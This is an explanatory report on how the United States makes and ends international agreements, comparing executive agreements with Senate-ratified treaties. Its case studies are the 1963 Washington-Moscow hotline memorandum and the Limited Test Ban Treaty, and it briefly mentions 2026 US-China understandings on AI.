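# Executive agreements and ratified treaties in US risk-reduction accords, from the 1963 hotline to AI

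## How the United States enters and leaves international agreements

The United States can make binding agreements with other governments in several ways under domestic law. The Constitution describes only one, the treaty, which the president may ratify only after two-thirds of the senators present consent. Since the first years of the republic, presidents have also concluded agreements without that vote, known as executive agreements. Cold War accords meant to lower the danger of nuclear war took both forms. The United States and the Soviet Union used executive agreements to set up their hotline in 1963 and to set rules for avoiding naval incidents in 1972. Presidents sent the Senate the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned all but underground nuclear tests, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defenses.

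These accords also differ in what they require. The hotline and the naval rules are risk-reduction accords, which set up communication, notice or rules of conduct to prevent accidents and misreadings without changing the size of either arsenal. The test ban and the ABM Treaty are arms-limitation accords, which cap, ban or reduce weapons or their testing. If a hotline takes less time to arrange than a test ban, the reason may be that it involves no Senate vote or that neither side has to give up a weapon. It is similarly hard to separate the effects of legal form and content in the understandings on artificial intelligence that the United States and China reached in 2026. American law needs to be explained first because it partly determines which accords can take which form.

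### Four legal forms

An accord's legal form means the domestic process by which the United States enters it and whether it is legally binding. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for members of Congress, sets out the usual categories and warns that "treaty" has two meanings. In international law it means any binding agreement between states, but in American usage it means only an agreement that has gone through the Senate under Article II of the Constitution. From here on, "treaty" has the American meaning.

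| Form | Who must approve | Binding in international law? | Who can end it for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president, with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present | Yes | In practice the president; whether Congress can restrict this is unsettled |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president, with legislation passed by ordinary majorities in both houses | Yes | The president, unless the legislation restricts it; Congress has also ordered terminations |
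| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Yes | The president alone |
| Political commitment | The president, or officials acting under the president | No | The president alone |

Treaties require more steps than other international agreements. The executive branch negotiates and signs the treaty, and the president sends it to the Senate, which votes on a resolution consenting to ratification. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block it. *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (Heitshusen 2026) describes the procedure. Ratification itself is the president's act, not the Senate's, and most modern treaties become binding only when the parties exchange or deposit the documents that record it. The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent, and the president cannot ratify without accepting them. The Senate has used this power since the 1790s, when it insisted on suspending one article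 of the Jay Treaty with Britain. The British still ratified the treaty.

A congressional-executive agreement replaces the two-thirds vote with an ordinary law. Congress can give its permission before negotiations begin, as it did in 1792 when it let the postmaster general arrange mail exchanges with foreign post offices. It can also approve a text the president has already signed, as with the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) describes a variant called "report-and-wait", in which the executive must send Congress the text and then wait for a set period. Some report-and-wait laws let the agreement take effect unless Congress votes to disapprove it, while others require Congress to pass a new law first.

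A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers. The State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of its Foreign Affairs Manual, lists four of them: representing the nation abroad, receiving ambassadors and recognizing governments, commanding the armed forces, and seeing that the laws are faithfully executed. These powers readily cover a hotline or a rule for ships at sea, since the president already directs both the diplomats and the navy. The outer limits of the president's authority to make such agreements are vague. The Supreme Court has upheld sole executive agreements that settled claims against foreign governments, but it has said little about other subjects. Mulligan finds it unclear whether courts would give effect to an agreement that Congress opposes when the president's power over the subject is ambiguous.

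Some executive agreements rest on an earlier treaty. In 1957 the Supreme Court gave effect to an arrangement with Japan on criminal jurisdiction over American troops, partly because senators had known of the plan when they approved the underlying security treaty. Other agreements rest on a mixture of authorities. Presidents have sometimes joined agreements on the ground that existing statutes already let them carry out the terms, even though no statute authorized them to make the agreements. Defenders of this practice say it is enough that the agreement requires no change in domestic law and that Congress has not objected. Critics reply that each agreement needs a specific source of authority in the Constitution, a treaty or a statute. The dispute continues in trade policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* lists 2025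 deals with Britain and the European Union among those that presidents made without advance approval from Congress.

Treaties, congressional-executive agreements and sole executive agreements bind the United States equally in international law, because in each case the country has consented to be bound. Which American institutions took part in the decision and how the country carries out its promise are domestic matters. A government that cut off a hotline it had promised by executive agreement to maintain would break international law, as would one that tested a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere in breach of a treaty.

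The forms of agreement rank differently in US law. Treaties and congressional-executive agreements can have the same force as a federal statute, in which case courts resolve a conflict by applying whichever came later. Courts have ranked sole executive agreements below conflicting statutes on matters that the Constitution gives to Congress. Some promises need further legislation whatever their form. For example, lower courts have held that a treaty alone cannot appropriate public money.

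A political commitment is a promise that the governments do not intend to be legally binding. The best-known example is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 states made pledges about borders, human rights and military confidence-building. Breaking such a commitment has political and moral consequences but creates no legal liability. In a 2025 submission to the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, the United States praised these instruments for allowing cooperation with minimal procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) quotes that submission and notes that senators had concluded from the growing use of these instruments that they could see less and less of what the executive was promising.

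### How officials choose between them

The Constitution has no rule for when a binding agreement must go to the Senate, and the courts have declined to supply one. When opponents of NAFTA argued that it should have been a treaty, a federal appeals court held in 2001 that the choice of form was a political question, to be settled by the elected branches. Scholars disagree about how free the choice is. Some, including Bruce Ackerman and David Golove, regard the congressional-executive agreement as a complete substitute for a treaty. John Yoo has argued that some subjects, including arms control, still require a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

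In practice, the State Department therefore makes the decision, under rules known as the Circular 175 procedure, after a department circular of December 13, 1955. The Secretary of State or a delegated officer must give written authorization before anyone negotiates a treaty or other significant agreement, or even holds exploratory talks. The office that wants the agreement submits a memorandum with a legal analysis of the authority for the form it recommends, and a draft text if it has one. Signing requires separate authorization, although an office may request both authorizations at once. If the form is in doubt, the department's treaty lawyers review the question first. If they think the doubt is serious, they consult the officials who deal with Congress, and the Secretary decides anything that remains unresolved.

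The State Department's manual gives these officials eight considerations to weigh:

1. how far the agreement involves commitments or risks for the nation as a whole;
2. whether the parties mean it to affect the laws of the individual states;
3. whether it can take effect without new legislation;
4. how the United States has handled similar agreements before;
5. which form Congress prefers;
6. how formal the agreement ought to be;
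7. how long it should last, how urgent it is, and whether it is routine;
8. what other countries usually do.

The manual assigns no weights to the considerations, so officials must still use judgment. The considerations also make it hard to compare treaties and executive agreements by their results. An agreement that puts the whole nation at risk is more likely to become a treaty, and it would probably have met more opposition in any form. Urgency is a reason to avoid the Senate, so if executive agreements turn out to be quicker, part of the difference will reflect the hurry that led officials to choose them. Under the fourth consideration, past choices also influence later ones. Arms-control agreements have usually gone to the Senate, and each one strengthens the precedent for the next.

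Congress has tried to get involved earlier in the process. In 1978 the Senate passed a resolution asking presidents to seek the advice of its Foreign Relations Committee on whether an agreement should be a treaty. The State Department later added consultation with congressional leaders to its procedure, but only "as appropriate".

These checks largely do not apply to political commitments. Agencies must consult the State Department before signing a binding agreement but need no specific authorization from it to make a political commitment, according to *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

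### The statute on arms limits

Congress has limited how the United States can enter accords that restrict weapons. The rule dates from the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, and its current text is section 2573(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. It forbids any action under that act or another act of Congress that would "obligate the United States to reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in "a militarily significant manner", unless the president uses the treaty power or Congress authorizes the obligation through "further affirmative legislation".

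The statute thus requires that arms limits be approved by either two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses. The requirement is meant to keep the president from acting alone. Congress used the second route, ordinary legislation, to approve the Interim Agreement of 1972, which restrained American and Soviet offensive missiles for five years.

The wording was stricter when the hotline, the test ban and the 1972 accords came about. The original text covered any obligation, however small, "to disarm or to reduce or to limit" the armed forces or armaments. Congress added the words about military significance when it rewrote the section in 1994. The Senate had already used the phrase in 1991, when it consented to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and declared that it would consider militarily significant limits only as Article II treaties. It repeated the point for the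 Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. That position is narrower than the statute, which also allows such limits through ordinary legislation. But the declarations state the Senate's view and do not repeal the statute's exception for such legislation.

The 1994 version does not define "militarily significant", so the executive branch, whose freedom the section is supposed to limit, makes the first judgment. The rewrite also changed "any other law" to "any other Act". A president who claimed to rely only on constitutional powers, not on an act of Congress, could try to argue that the prohibition does not apply. That argument would contradict the provision's evident purpose, and Congress would have a strong reply if it wanted to resist.

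An accord on communication falls outside the section under either wording. A hotline obliges each government to keep a channel open, but not to "reduce or limit" its missiles, ships or soldiers. Rules of conduct for warships are a closer case because they restrict what commanders may do. But "limit" stands beside "reduce" and next to "armaments", so it is most naturally read as referring to the size or capability of a force, and a navy that agrees not to simulate attacks on another navy's ships keeps all its own ships and guns. Political commitments probably fall outside the section too, because they do not legally "obligate" anyone.

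The statute therefore accounts for part of the pattern that an observer might otherwise attribute to the legal differences between executive agreements and treaties. Presidents can make risk-reduction accords on their own because these accords involve little that Congress has reserved for itself, while an accord that restricts the arsenal needs a vote in Congress.

### What Congress gets to see

The executive can make an international agreement without Congress voting on it or even knowing about it. In 1969 a Senate subcommittee began examining American security commitments abroad and discovered military assistance and base agreements that the executive had concluded without telling Congress. Senator Clifford Case responded with the bill that became the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, or Case Act. It required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of every international agreement other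 than a treaty within 60 days after it became binding. The act gave Congress no power to approve the agreements, and the texts often arrived late. Congress later demanded written explanations for delays and in some years cut off money for agreements it had not received on time.

The 1972 law did not cover political commitments. Congress changed that in December 2022, and the change took effect in September 2023. The State Department must now report every month on agreements that officials have signed or otherwise concluded, and report them again once they take effect. It must name the legal authority for each one and publish most texts within 120 days of their taking effect. The same duties apply to "qualifying non-binding instruments". A political commitment qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority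 member of either foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. The department's implementing rule, in the Federal Register (2023), set out criteria for judging significance, such as whether the commitment matters to relations with another country or creates a new risk for the whole nation.

In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee made a written request for the terms on which El Salvador had agreed to detain people removed from the United States, and the department's next report included the diplomatic notes.

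The gaps matter most for security accords. The statute exempts any political commitment made or carried out under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, where a good deal of military risk reduction takes place. It also requires officials to write down binding oral agreements but has no clear equivalent for oral political commitments, so it is uncertain whether officials must ever report to Congress a promise that two leaders make only in conversation. Under the regulations in the eCFR, the government's online code of federal rules, departing from the reporting procedure does not change a non-binding instrument's status or effectiveness.

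Compliance is incomplete even where the rules apply. The GAO found that 90 of the 311 agreements and qualifying political commitments that the State Department reported to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025 arrived late at one or both stages. The department had used the same statement of legal authority for all the political commitments, citing the president's power under Article II to conduct diplomacy.

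### How rare treaties have become

The use of executive agreements rose sharply after the Second World War. Mulligan reports estimates that they make up more than 90 percent of all international agreements the United States has concluded, with treaties making up the rest. The more recent GAO total of 311 cannot be used to update the treaty share because it combines binding agreements with political commitments and leaves out classified ones.

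Presidents often rely on statutes to make executive agreements, so these estimates do not measure how often they act alone. In the reports that the State Department had published through October 2025, it cited statutes more often than any other authority for executive agreements. It relied on Article II alone for only a few, including a security agreement with Ukraine and a status-of-forces agreement with Ecuador. The estimates also count a postal arrangement the same as a missile treaty. Arms control is one of a handful of fields, along with mutual defense, extradition and taxation, in which presidents have continued to seek the Senate's consent in all or many cases.

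### Who can end an agreement

The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. A president who can make a sole executive agreement or a political commitment alone can also end it alone, and so can a successor. The terms for leaving a congressional-executive agreement depend first on the underlying legislation. When Congress authorized membership in the World Health Organization in 1948, for instance, it specified a year's notice for withdrawal. In 1986, over President Reagan's veto, Congress ordered the Secretary of State to terminate an aviation agreement with South Africa. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, argued in 2018 that the president may withdraw without congressional approval if the statute does not address withdrawal.

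In practice, control over ending treaties has shifted largely from Congress to the president. In 1798, Congress declared four treaties with France no longer binding. Through the 19th century, the two branches generally acted together, with Congress or the Senate authorizing the president to give notice of termination or approving the notice afterward. Presidents began ending treaties on their own around the turn of the 20th century, and the practice became far more common under Franklin Roosevelt.

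In 1978 President Carter moved to end the mutual defense treaty with Taiwan as part of recognizing the government in Beijing, and members of Congress sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without a majority opinion and without deciding whether the Constitution allows a president to end a treaty alone. Four justices considered this a political question for Congress and the president to resolve, since both had ample means of defending their interests. Justice Powell thought the suit premature because the Senate had not yet passed a resolution against the termination. Justice Brennan would have upheld Carter's decision, but only because it followed from the power to recognize foreign governments. *Goldwater* therefore did not establish that presidents may end treaties alone, but its practical effect was close to that, since lower courts later dismissed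 similar suits against Presidents Reagan and George W. Bush.

The executive branch has since claimed broader power over withdrawal. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which permitted unarmed observation flights over its members' territory. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2020 that the requirement was unconstitutional because Congress cannot restrict the president's power to leave treaties. The opinion binds the executive branch but not the courts. Sokol (2025), a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, warns Congress that judges in a later case could treat its inaction on such claims as acquiescence.

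The United States needs the votes of as many as 67 senators to join a treaty, but in practice the president can withdraw from it alone. This weakens the usual argument that the Senate's consent constrains later presidents. Without a domestic veto on withdrawal, any constraint has to come from something else, such as the treaty's own withdrawal terms or the political consequences of abandoning an agreement that two-thirds of the Senate once supported.

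### Speed, durability and resistance

Comparing accords across sixty years requires measures that mean the same thing in each case. Speed should be measured over two periods, the first from an accord's proposal to its signature and the second from signature to entry into force. Legal form directly affects only the second. A sole executive agreement can bind on the day of signature, while a treaty must wait for the Senate. A congressional-executive agreement must wait unless Congress gave its permission in advance. A political commitment never legally enters into force, so its second period ends when the parties begin to apply it. The first period depends mainly on what the governments want from each other and how far apart they start. Legal form can still affect it indirectly, if negotiators who expect a Senate fight spend longer on provisions they can defend there.

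Durability also has two parts: how long an accord stays legally in force, and how long the parties comply with it. A government may violate an agreement for years before anyone ends it, and two governments may keep respecting limits after the legal obligation has expired. For political commitments, only compliance can be measured. Statistical evidence, rather than the rules of withdrawal, is needed to determine whether treaties outlast executive agreements by either measure.

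Domestic resistance means opposition inside the United States that delays, changes, blocks or later reverses an accord. It shows up in postponed votes, Senate conditions, funding restrictions, lawsuits, and withdrawals by a later president. This is the hardest of the three to compare fairly, because hearings and a recorded vote make opposition to a treaty public. An executive agreement may face the same opposition without any record of it, so a lack of recorded opposition is weak evidence that an accord had support.

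## 1963: the hotline memorandum and the Limited Test Ban Treaty

In the summer of 1963 the Kennedy administration made two accords with the Soviet Union. On June 20 diplomats in Geneva signed a memorandum creating the hotline, and it became binding on both governments the same day. On August 5 the foreign ministers of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow, but it became binding only on October 10, after the Senate had held hearings and voted. The accords are easier to compare because the same leaders made both after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, although one set up a communications link and the other restricted nuclear weapons testing.

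### Slow messages in the missile crisis

During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to each other mainly through embassies, whose staff had to encode, transmit, decode and translate each letter. Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode the 3,000-word message in which Khrushchev first offered a settlement, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a technical history of the link. By the time the White House had drafted a reply, Moscow had sent a second, tougher message. Both leaders ended up communicating through the news media, which were faster than diplomatic channels.

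The teletype machines of the 1963 hotline sent about 66 words a minute. Khrushchev's letter would have taken some 45 minutes.

The link carried only text, although films later popularized the image of a red telephone. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that the two governments decided against a telephone because the leaders would have depended on rapid interpretation. A written message gave the recipient time to read it carefully before responding. Voice encryption in the 1960s was also too weak for conversations at this level.

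### How the Geneva talks produced a separate accord

The idea of a hotline predated the crisis. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed one in 1958, and in 1960 the editor of the magazine *Parade* appealed for one in an open letter to Khrushchev and President Eisenhower. American military officers and diplomats reportedly objected because they disliked the idea of a president dealing with Moscow without their knowledge. This early resistance came from inside the executive branch, so a Senate vote would not have affected it.

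The Federation of American Scientists' page *Hot Line Agreements* traces formal discussion of the proposal in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which met in Geneva from 1962. In April 1962 the United States included "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in its outline of a treaty on general disarmament. The Soviet draft from March contained nothing similar. Moscow added improved communications in July, but only as an inseparable part of its whole disarmament program, so under its proposal a telegraph line would have to wait for agreement on general disarmament.

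An American working paper of December 12, 1962, removed that obstacle. It proposed several measures to reduce the risk of war, including communications links between major capitals, and suggested that governments could adopt them together or one at a time. The acting American and Soviet representatives, Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin, signed the hotline memorandum 190 days later. Separating the hotline from general disarmament probably saved more time than avoiding the Senate did.

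### What the memorandum requires

The main text of the hotline accord, formally a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), has three short paragraphs. The governments agree to set up a direct link "as soon as technically feasible" for use in an emergency. Each is responsible for the arrangements on its own territory. Each must keep the link working continuously and promptly deliver any message to its head of government.

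An annex specifies a telegraph cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The backup proved useful because a Danish bulldozer operator and a Finnish farmer each accidentally cut the cable. Moscow writes in Russian and Washington in English, so the recipient translates. Each country gave four sets of teleprinters to the other. The United States paid for the cable as far as London, the Soviet Union paid from Helsinki onward, and they split the cost in between.

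The hotline's encryption had to work between two governments that did not trust each other. Each side prepared the random key tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other capital. The machines that combined these tapes with the text came from a Norwegian manufacturer and were sold commercially for about $1,000, so neither government had to reveal secret methods.

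The memorandum's obligations are light. It does not require a leader to send or answer a message, and it does not define an emergency. In Geneva the Americans had argued against listing in advance the situations that would justify using the link. The memorandum also sets no duration or withdrawal procedure. The accord needed no inspectors because operators could check compliance by testing the line, which they did every day.

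The American teleprinters reached Moscow in July on the plane of Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy to the test ban negotiations. The Soviet machines arrived in Washington on August 20, and the link opened on August 30, 71 days after the memorandum became legally binding.

### Republican criticism

The *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow by Direct Telecommunications Facilities* (1963) called the hotline "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament" and expressed hope that broader agreements would follow. The State Department published the text, so critics knew what the administration had promised.

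The Republican Party attacked the decision in its 1964 election platform, complaining that Kennedy's administration had alienated allies by opening a hotline "first with a sworn enemy rather than with a proven friend". It described the link as part of a wider policy of accommodation, which it compared to the Munich agreement of 1938. In the platform, the party objected to the administration's diplomatic priorities but did not argue that the link would weaken American forces.

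By the time of this criticism, the memorandum had been in force for more than a year, and the president had needed no one's consent to make it. Without a vote on the agreement, opponents could not propose a reservation or demand that Kennedy set up a line to London or Paris first. Congress could in principle have refused money for the circuits, but opponents would have needed a majority to vote against an inexpensive device for preventing accidental war, whereas a treaty can be blocked by just over a third of the senators voting.

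The Senate would not necessarily have rejected the hotline. The opposition amounted to a passage in a party platform and looks weak, though no one measured it because there were no hearings. Later Republican presidents did not share the objection. Nixon, Reagan and George W. Bush presided over the main upgrades to the link.

### Upgrades without the Senate

Nixon's agreement came first. During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), American and Soviet negotiators created a working group on the hotline because officials worried that it might not survive an attack. Under the agreement, signed on September 30, 1971, the United States supplied a circuit through the commercial Intelsat satellites and the Soviet Union supplied another through its own Molniya satellites. The agreement took effect at signature, but engineering and testing lasted more than six years, and the satellite circuits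 did not begin service until January 1978.

In an exchange of diplomatic notes in Washington on July 17, 1984, the two governments agreed to add fax machines, which could send maps and drawings as well as text. The American note, reproduced in the *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984), provided that the agreement would take effect on the date of the Soviet embassy's reply, which came the same day. The fax service began in 1986. Another exchange of notes on June 24, 1988, updated the terms, and operators shut down the teletype circuits that year.

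Congress influenced the 1984 hotline upgrade even though the agreement bypassed the Senate's treaty procedure. Its defense authorization act for 1983 had required the executive branch to study ways of reducing the risk of nuclear war, and that study led Reagan to propose the fax link. Congress could therefore ask for the improvement in ordinary legislation and leave the executive to negotiate the terms.

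On October 30, 2008, the United States and Russia signed a further agreement, for a Direct Secure Communications System, which again took effect at signature. The *Executive Agreements Database* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2008) lists the Constitution as its only domestic authority, which makes it a sole executive agreement, one the president can conclude without Congress. The earlier hotline agreements probably rested on the same presidential powers. A State Department cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008) shows that the last sentence the negotiators settled made each party's activities subject to appropriated funds, so US spending under the agreement still depended on Congress.

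The hotline memorandum's status as an executive agreement made these changes easier, but so did its wording. The 1963 annex let authorized representatives add a second telegraph cable by mutual consent and let the responsible agencies settle technical matters between themselves. A treaty can contain similar clauses. If the memorandum had gone to the Senate in 1963 with the same annex, officials could still have made minor technical changes without a new vote, though new satellite circuits might have required one.

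### The link in 2025 and 2026

The United States sent a message over the hotline when Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Washington and Moscow exchanged messages almost two dozen times, partly so that the Soviets would not misread the movements of American warships in the Mediterranean. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara discovered during that war that the American end of the line was in the Pentagon, not the White House, and ordered a connection between the two. Nixon used the hotline during the wars of 1971 in South Asia and 1973 in the Middle East. Neither government has published a full list of the times it was used.

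The hotline's present condition is harder to establish, because recent statements come from Russian officials and seem to contradict one another. In November 2024, TASS's *Moscow-Washington hotline not in use now* reported that Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov, asked whether the 1963 channel was still active, said it was not. He said the presidents now had a special protected channel that also allowed video, though there had been no recent contact through it. The following March, according to TASS's *Hotline between Moscow and Washington remains in place*, Peskov said that a hotline between the presidents remained in place and that the Biden administration had hardly used it.

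Life.ru's *The Hotlines Are Working* (2026) reported that Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said in June 2026 that the hotlines were working. The statements are consistent if Peskov's first answer concerned the old equipment and the later ones the newer secure system. If so, the governments have retired the 1963 equipment and kept a working link between the leaders.

The link has outlasted most other contact on nuclear weapons. Ryabkov said on October 20, 2026, that Russia and the United States had no arms control dialogue beyond occasional meetings of senior officials at international events (Korovina, 2026, *Russian Foreign Ministry Reports No Dialogue with the US on Arms Control*). Keeping a line open takes little effort and does not require the two sides to agree on anything else. But the silence that Peskov described in 2024 shows that a working line does not guarantee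 communication, and the same limit applies to a channel for AI incidents.

### Three related agreements

The governments supplemented the hotline with three accords that required them to exchange specific information. All three were executive agreements, and each entered into force the day it was signed.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Accidents Measures Agreement on September 30, 1971, together with an agreement to add satellite links to the hotline. The Accidents Measures Agreement commits each side to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Each must immediately notify the other of an accident that could lead to a nuclear explosion, and of unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. Each must also give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its territory toward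 the other country.

The 1987 agreement created Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, an idea that Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had promoted. The centers opened in 1988 and handle routine traffic, including the notices that arms control agreements require, while the hotline is for heads of government. In 2013, the White House announced that the two countries would also use the centers to ask each other about cyber incidents. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Sign New Hotline Pact* describes an updated agreement on the centers that the two foreign ministers signed in October 2013, when relations were already cooling.

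The launch notification agreement of May 31, 1988, requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice, sent through the risk reduction centers, gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads should land.

| Executive agreement | Signed and in force | What it provides | Start of service |
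|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline memorandum | June 20, 1963 | Teletype link between the capitals | August 30, 1963 |
| Hotline modernization | September 30, 1971 | Two satellite circuits | January 1978 |
| Accidents Measures Agreement | September 30, 1971 | Notice of nuclear accidents and some launches | No new equipment needed |
| Hotline expansion | July 17, 1984 | Fax transmission | 1986 |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | September 15, 1987 | Centers for exchanging notices | 1988 |
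| Launch notification | May 31, 1988 | 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile launches | No new equipment needed |

The 1988 agreement has outlasted treaties that covered the same missiles. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, also provided for launch notices, and it expired in February 2026. A Russian military analyst quoted in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* urged both countries to continue them. The duty to give notice survived New START because the governments had also put it in a separate accord, the 1988 agreement. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, its foreign ministry said it would keep observing the 1988 agreement, and in June 2026 Ryabkov said the understandings on missile launches and large strategic exercises remained in place.

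An executive agreement can be signed and never carried out. A June 2000 memorandum, reproduced in the White House's *The President's Trip to Europe*, built on the 1971 accord by providing for a joint center in Moscow where American and Russian officers would share missile-warning data. The memorandum did not need a Senate vote, but the center never opened, in part because the governments could not agree on who would pay taxes and bear liability for the work.

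### Why the test ban took longer to negotiate

Governments had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since the mid-1950s, when fallout from large atmospheric tests alarmed the public. The main dispute concerned underground tests. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. By early 1963 it had reduced its demand to seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered two or three and regarded anything more as cover for espionage.

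A government that secretly violated the test ban might develop better warheads while its rival complied. The hotline posed no comparable problem, because the next daily test would reveal any failure by one government to maintain its end, and the other would lose only the use of the line.

Negotiators eventually left underground tests out of the ban. On August 27, 1962, the United States and Britain had proposed a draft treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect explosions from outside the other's territory. The Soviet Union rejected it at the time, but Khrushchev accepted a limited ban in July 1963. Harriman, the British minister Lord Hailsham and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, completed the text in Moscow in under two weeks.

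The Senate probably affected this outcome before it had a treaty to consider. Kennedy knew that a complete ban with few inspections would have trouble getting two-thirds of the vote, and senators had been attacking the administration's concessions on inspections since the winter. In May 1963, 34 senators led by Thomas Dodd and Hubert Humphrey sponsored a resolution supporting a ban that exempted underground tests. The need for the Senate's consent thus gave Kennedy a reason to choose the narrower ban, as did Soviet resistance to inspections.

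### The hearings and the Joint Chiefs' safeguards

To prepare for the Senate vote, the administration took six senators from both parties to the signing in Moscow on August 5. Kennedy sent the treaty to the Senate three days later, and from August 12 to August 27 the Foreign Relations Committee heard from cabinet members, military commanders, scientists and members of the public. The broad original wording of the 1961 statute on arms limits gave the administration another reason not to act alone.

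Defense Secretary McNamara testified that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and that a limited ban would help it stay ahead, since both sides could keep testing underground. The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, urged senators to reject the treaty. He argued that only tests in the atmosphere could show how missile defenses would perform amid nuclear explosions, and that the Soviet Union might have learned more from its very large tests of 1961 and 1962. John Stennis's Armed Services subcommittee held separate hearings, and most of its members concluded that the treaty had serious military disadvantages.

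The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, could have ended the treaty's chances. They also saw military disadvantages, but they judged that its political benefits made it acceptable if the government adopted four safeguards:

1. a vigorous and continuing program of underground tests;
2. modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
3. the ability to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty or national security required it;
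4. better means of detecting violations and of following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

The demand for readiness to resume testing arose because the Soviet Union had ended an informal halt to testing in 1961 with a long series of explosions, and the United States had needed months to resume its own atmospheric tests.

Kennedy accepted the safeguards and confirmed them in a letter to the Senate's party leaders in September. The letter also assured them that the treaty did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war, a point that former President Eisenhower had raised. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, read the letter to the Senate and announced his support for the treaty. Senators then defeated a proposal by Barry Goldwater to delay the treaty until Soviet forces left Cuba.

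On September 24 the Senate consented to the treaty by 80 votes to 19, with 66 votes needed. Fifty-five Democrats and 25 Republicans voted for it, while 11 Democrats, most of them from the South, and eight Republicans voted against it. Kennedy ratified it on October 7, and it entered into force on October 10, when the three governments deposited their documents of ratification.

The safeguards were promises from a president to Congress and the military. They were not part of the treaty, so they neither bound the Soviet Union nor required its agreement, but they had large practical effects. The United States conducted most of its more than 1,000 nuclear tests after 1963, underground, and kept a Pacific island ready for atmospheric tests into the 1970s. The Senate's involvement helped produce a treaty that greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Later administrations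 also offered safeguards when they sought support for further test bans.

### How much of the difference was due to legal form?

The test ban treaty entered into force 66 days after it was signed, and 50 of those days passed before the Senate voted. The hotline memorandum took effect the day it was signed. A fuller comparison would also include the time from the first formal proposal of each accord, in roughly its final form, to its signature.

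| | Hotline memorandum | Limited Test Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | December 12, 1962 | August 27, 1962 |
| Signature | June 20, 1963 | August 5, 1963 |
| Proposal to signature | 190 days | 343 days |
| Senate vote | None | September 24, 1963 |
| Entry into force | June 20, 1963 | October 10, 1963 |
| Signature to entry into force | 0 days | 66 days |
| Total | 190 days | 409 days |

On these dates, the test ban took 219 days longer than the hotline memorandum, and 153 of those days, about 70 percent, came before anyone had signed it. If the count for the test ban begins with the first negotiations in the 1950s, the period between signature and entry into force is about 2 percent of the total. Negotiations took most of the time on either count, and their length depended mainly on the content of the accords and on relations between the governments. The Congressional Research Service's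 *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) finds that the length of later negotiations over strategic weapons also depended on the wider relationship between the governments.

The Senate was not the only cause of the 66-day delay. The treaty required all three original parties to ratify it, so it would not have bound them at signature even if Kennedy could have approved it alone. The delay also had little practical effect, because neither superpower had tested in the atmosphere since 1962 and Kennedy had announced on June 10, 1963, that the United States would not be the first to resume. The hotline, by contrast, could not be used until its machines were running. Measured from signature, getting it running took five days longer than bringing the test ban into force.

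Legal form had a clearer effect on domestic resistance, because the need for a two-thirds vote in the Senate gave critics bargaining power. Teller and the Joint Chiefs objected on grounds of weapons testing, so they would have objected whatever legal form Kennedy had chosen, and they would have had no reason to oppose a treaty on the hotline. But Kennedy needed the Chiefs to testify in favor of the test ban, and they could state their conditions to a committee that was bound to ask for their opinion. If he had been able to ban tests by executive agreement, the Chiefs might still have asked for safeguards in private, but with less chance of getting them.

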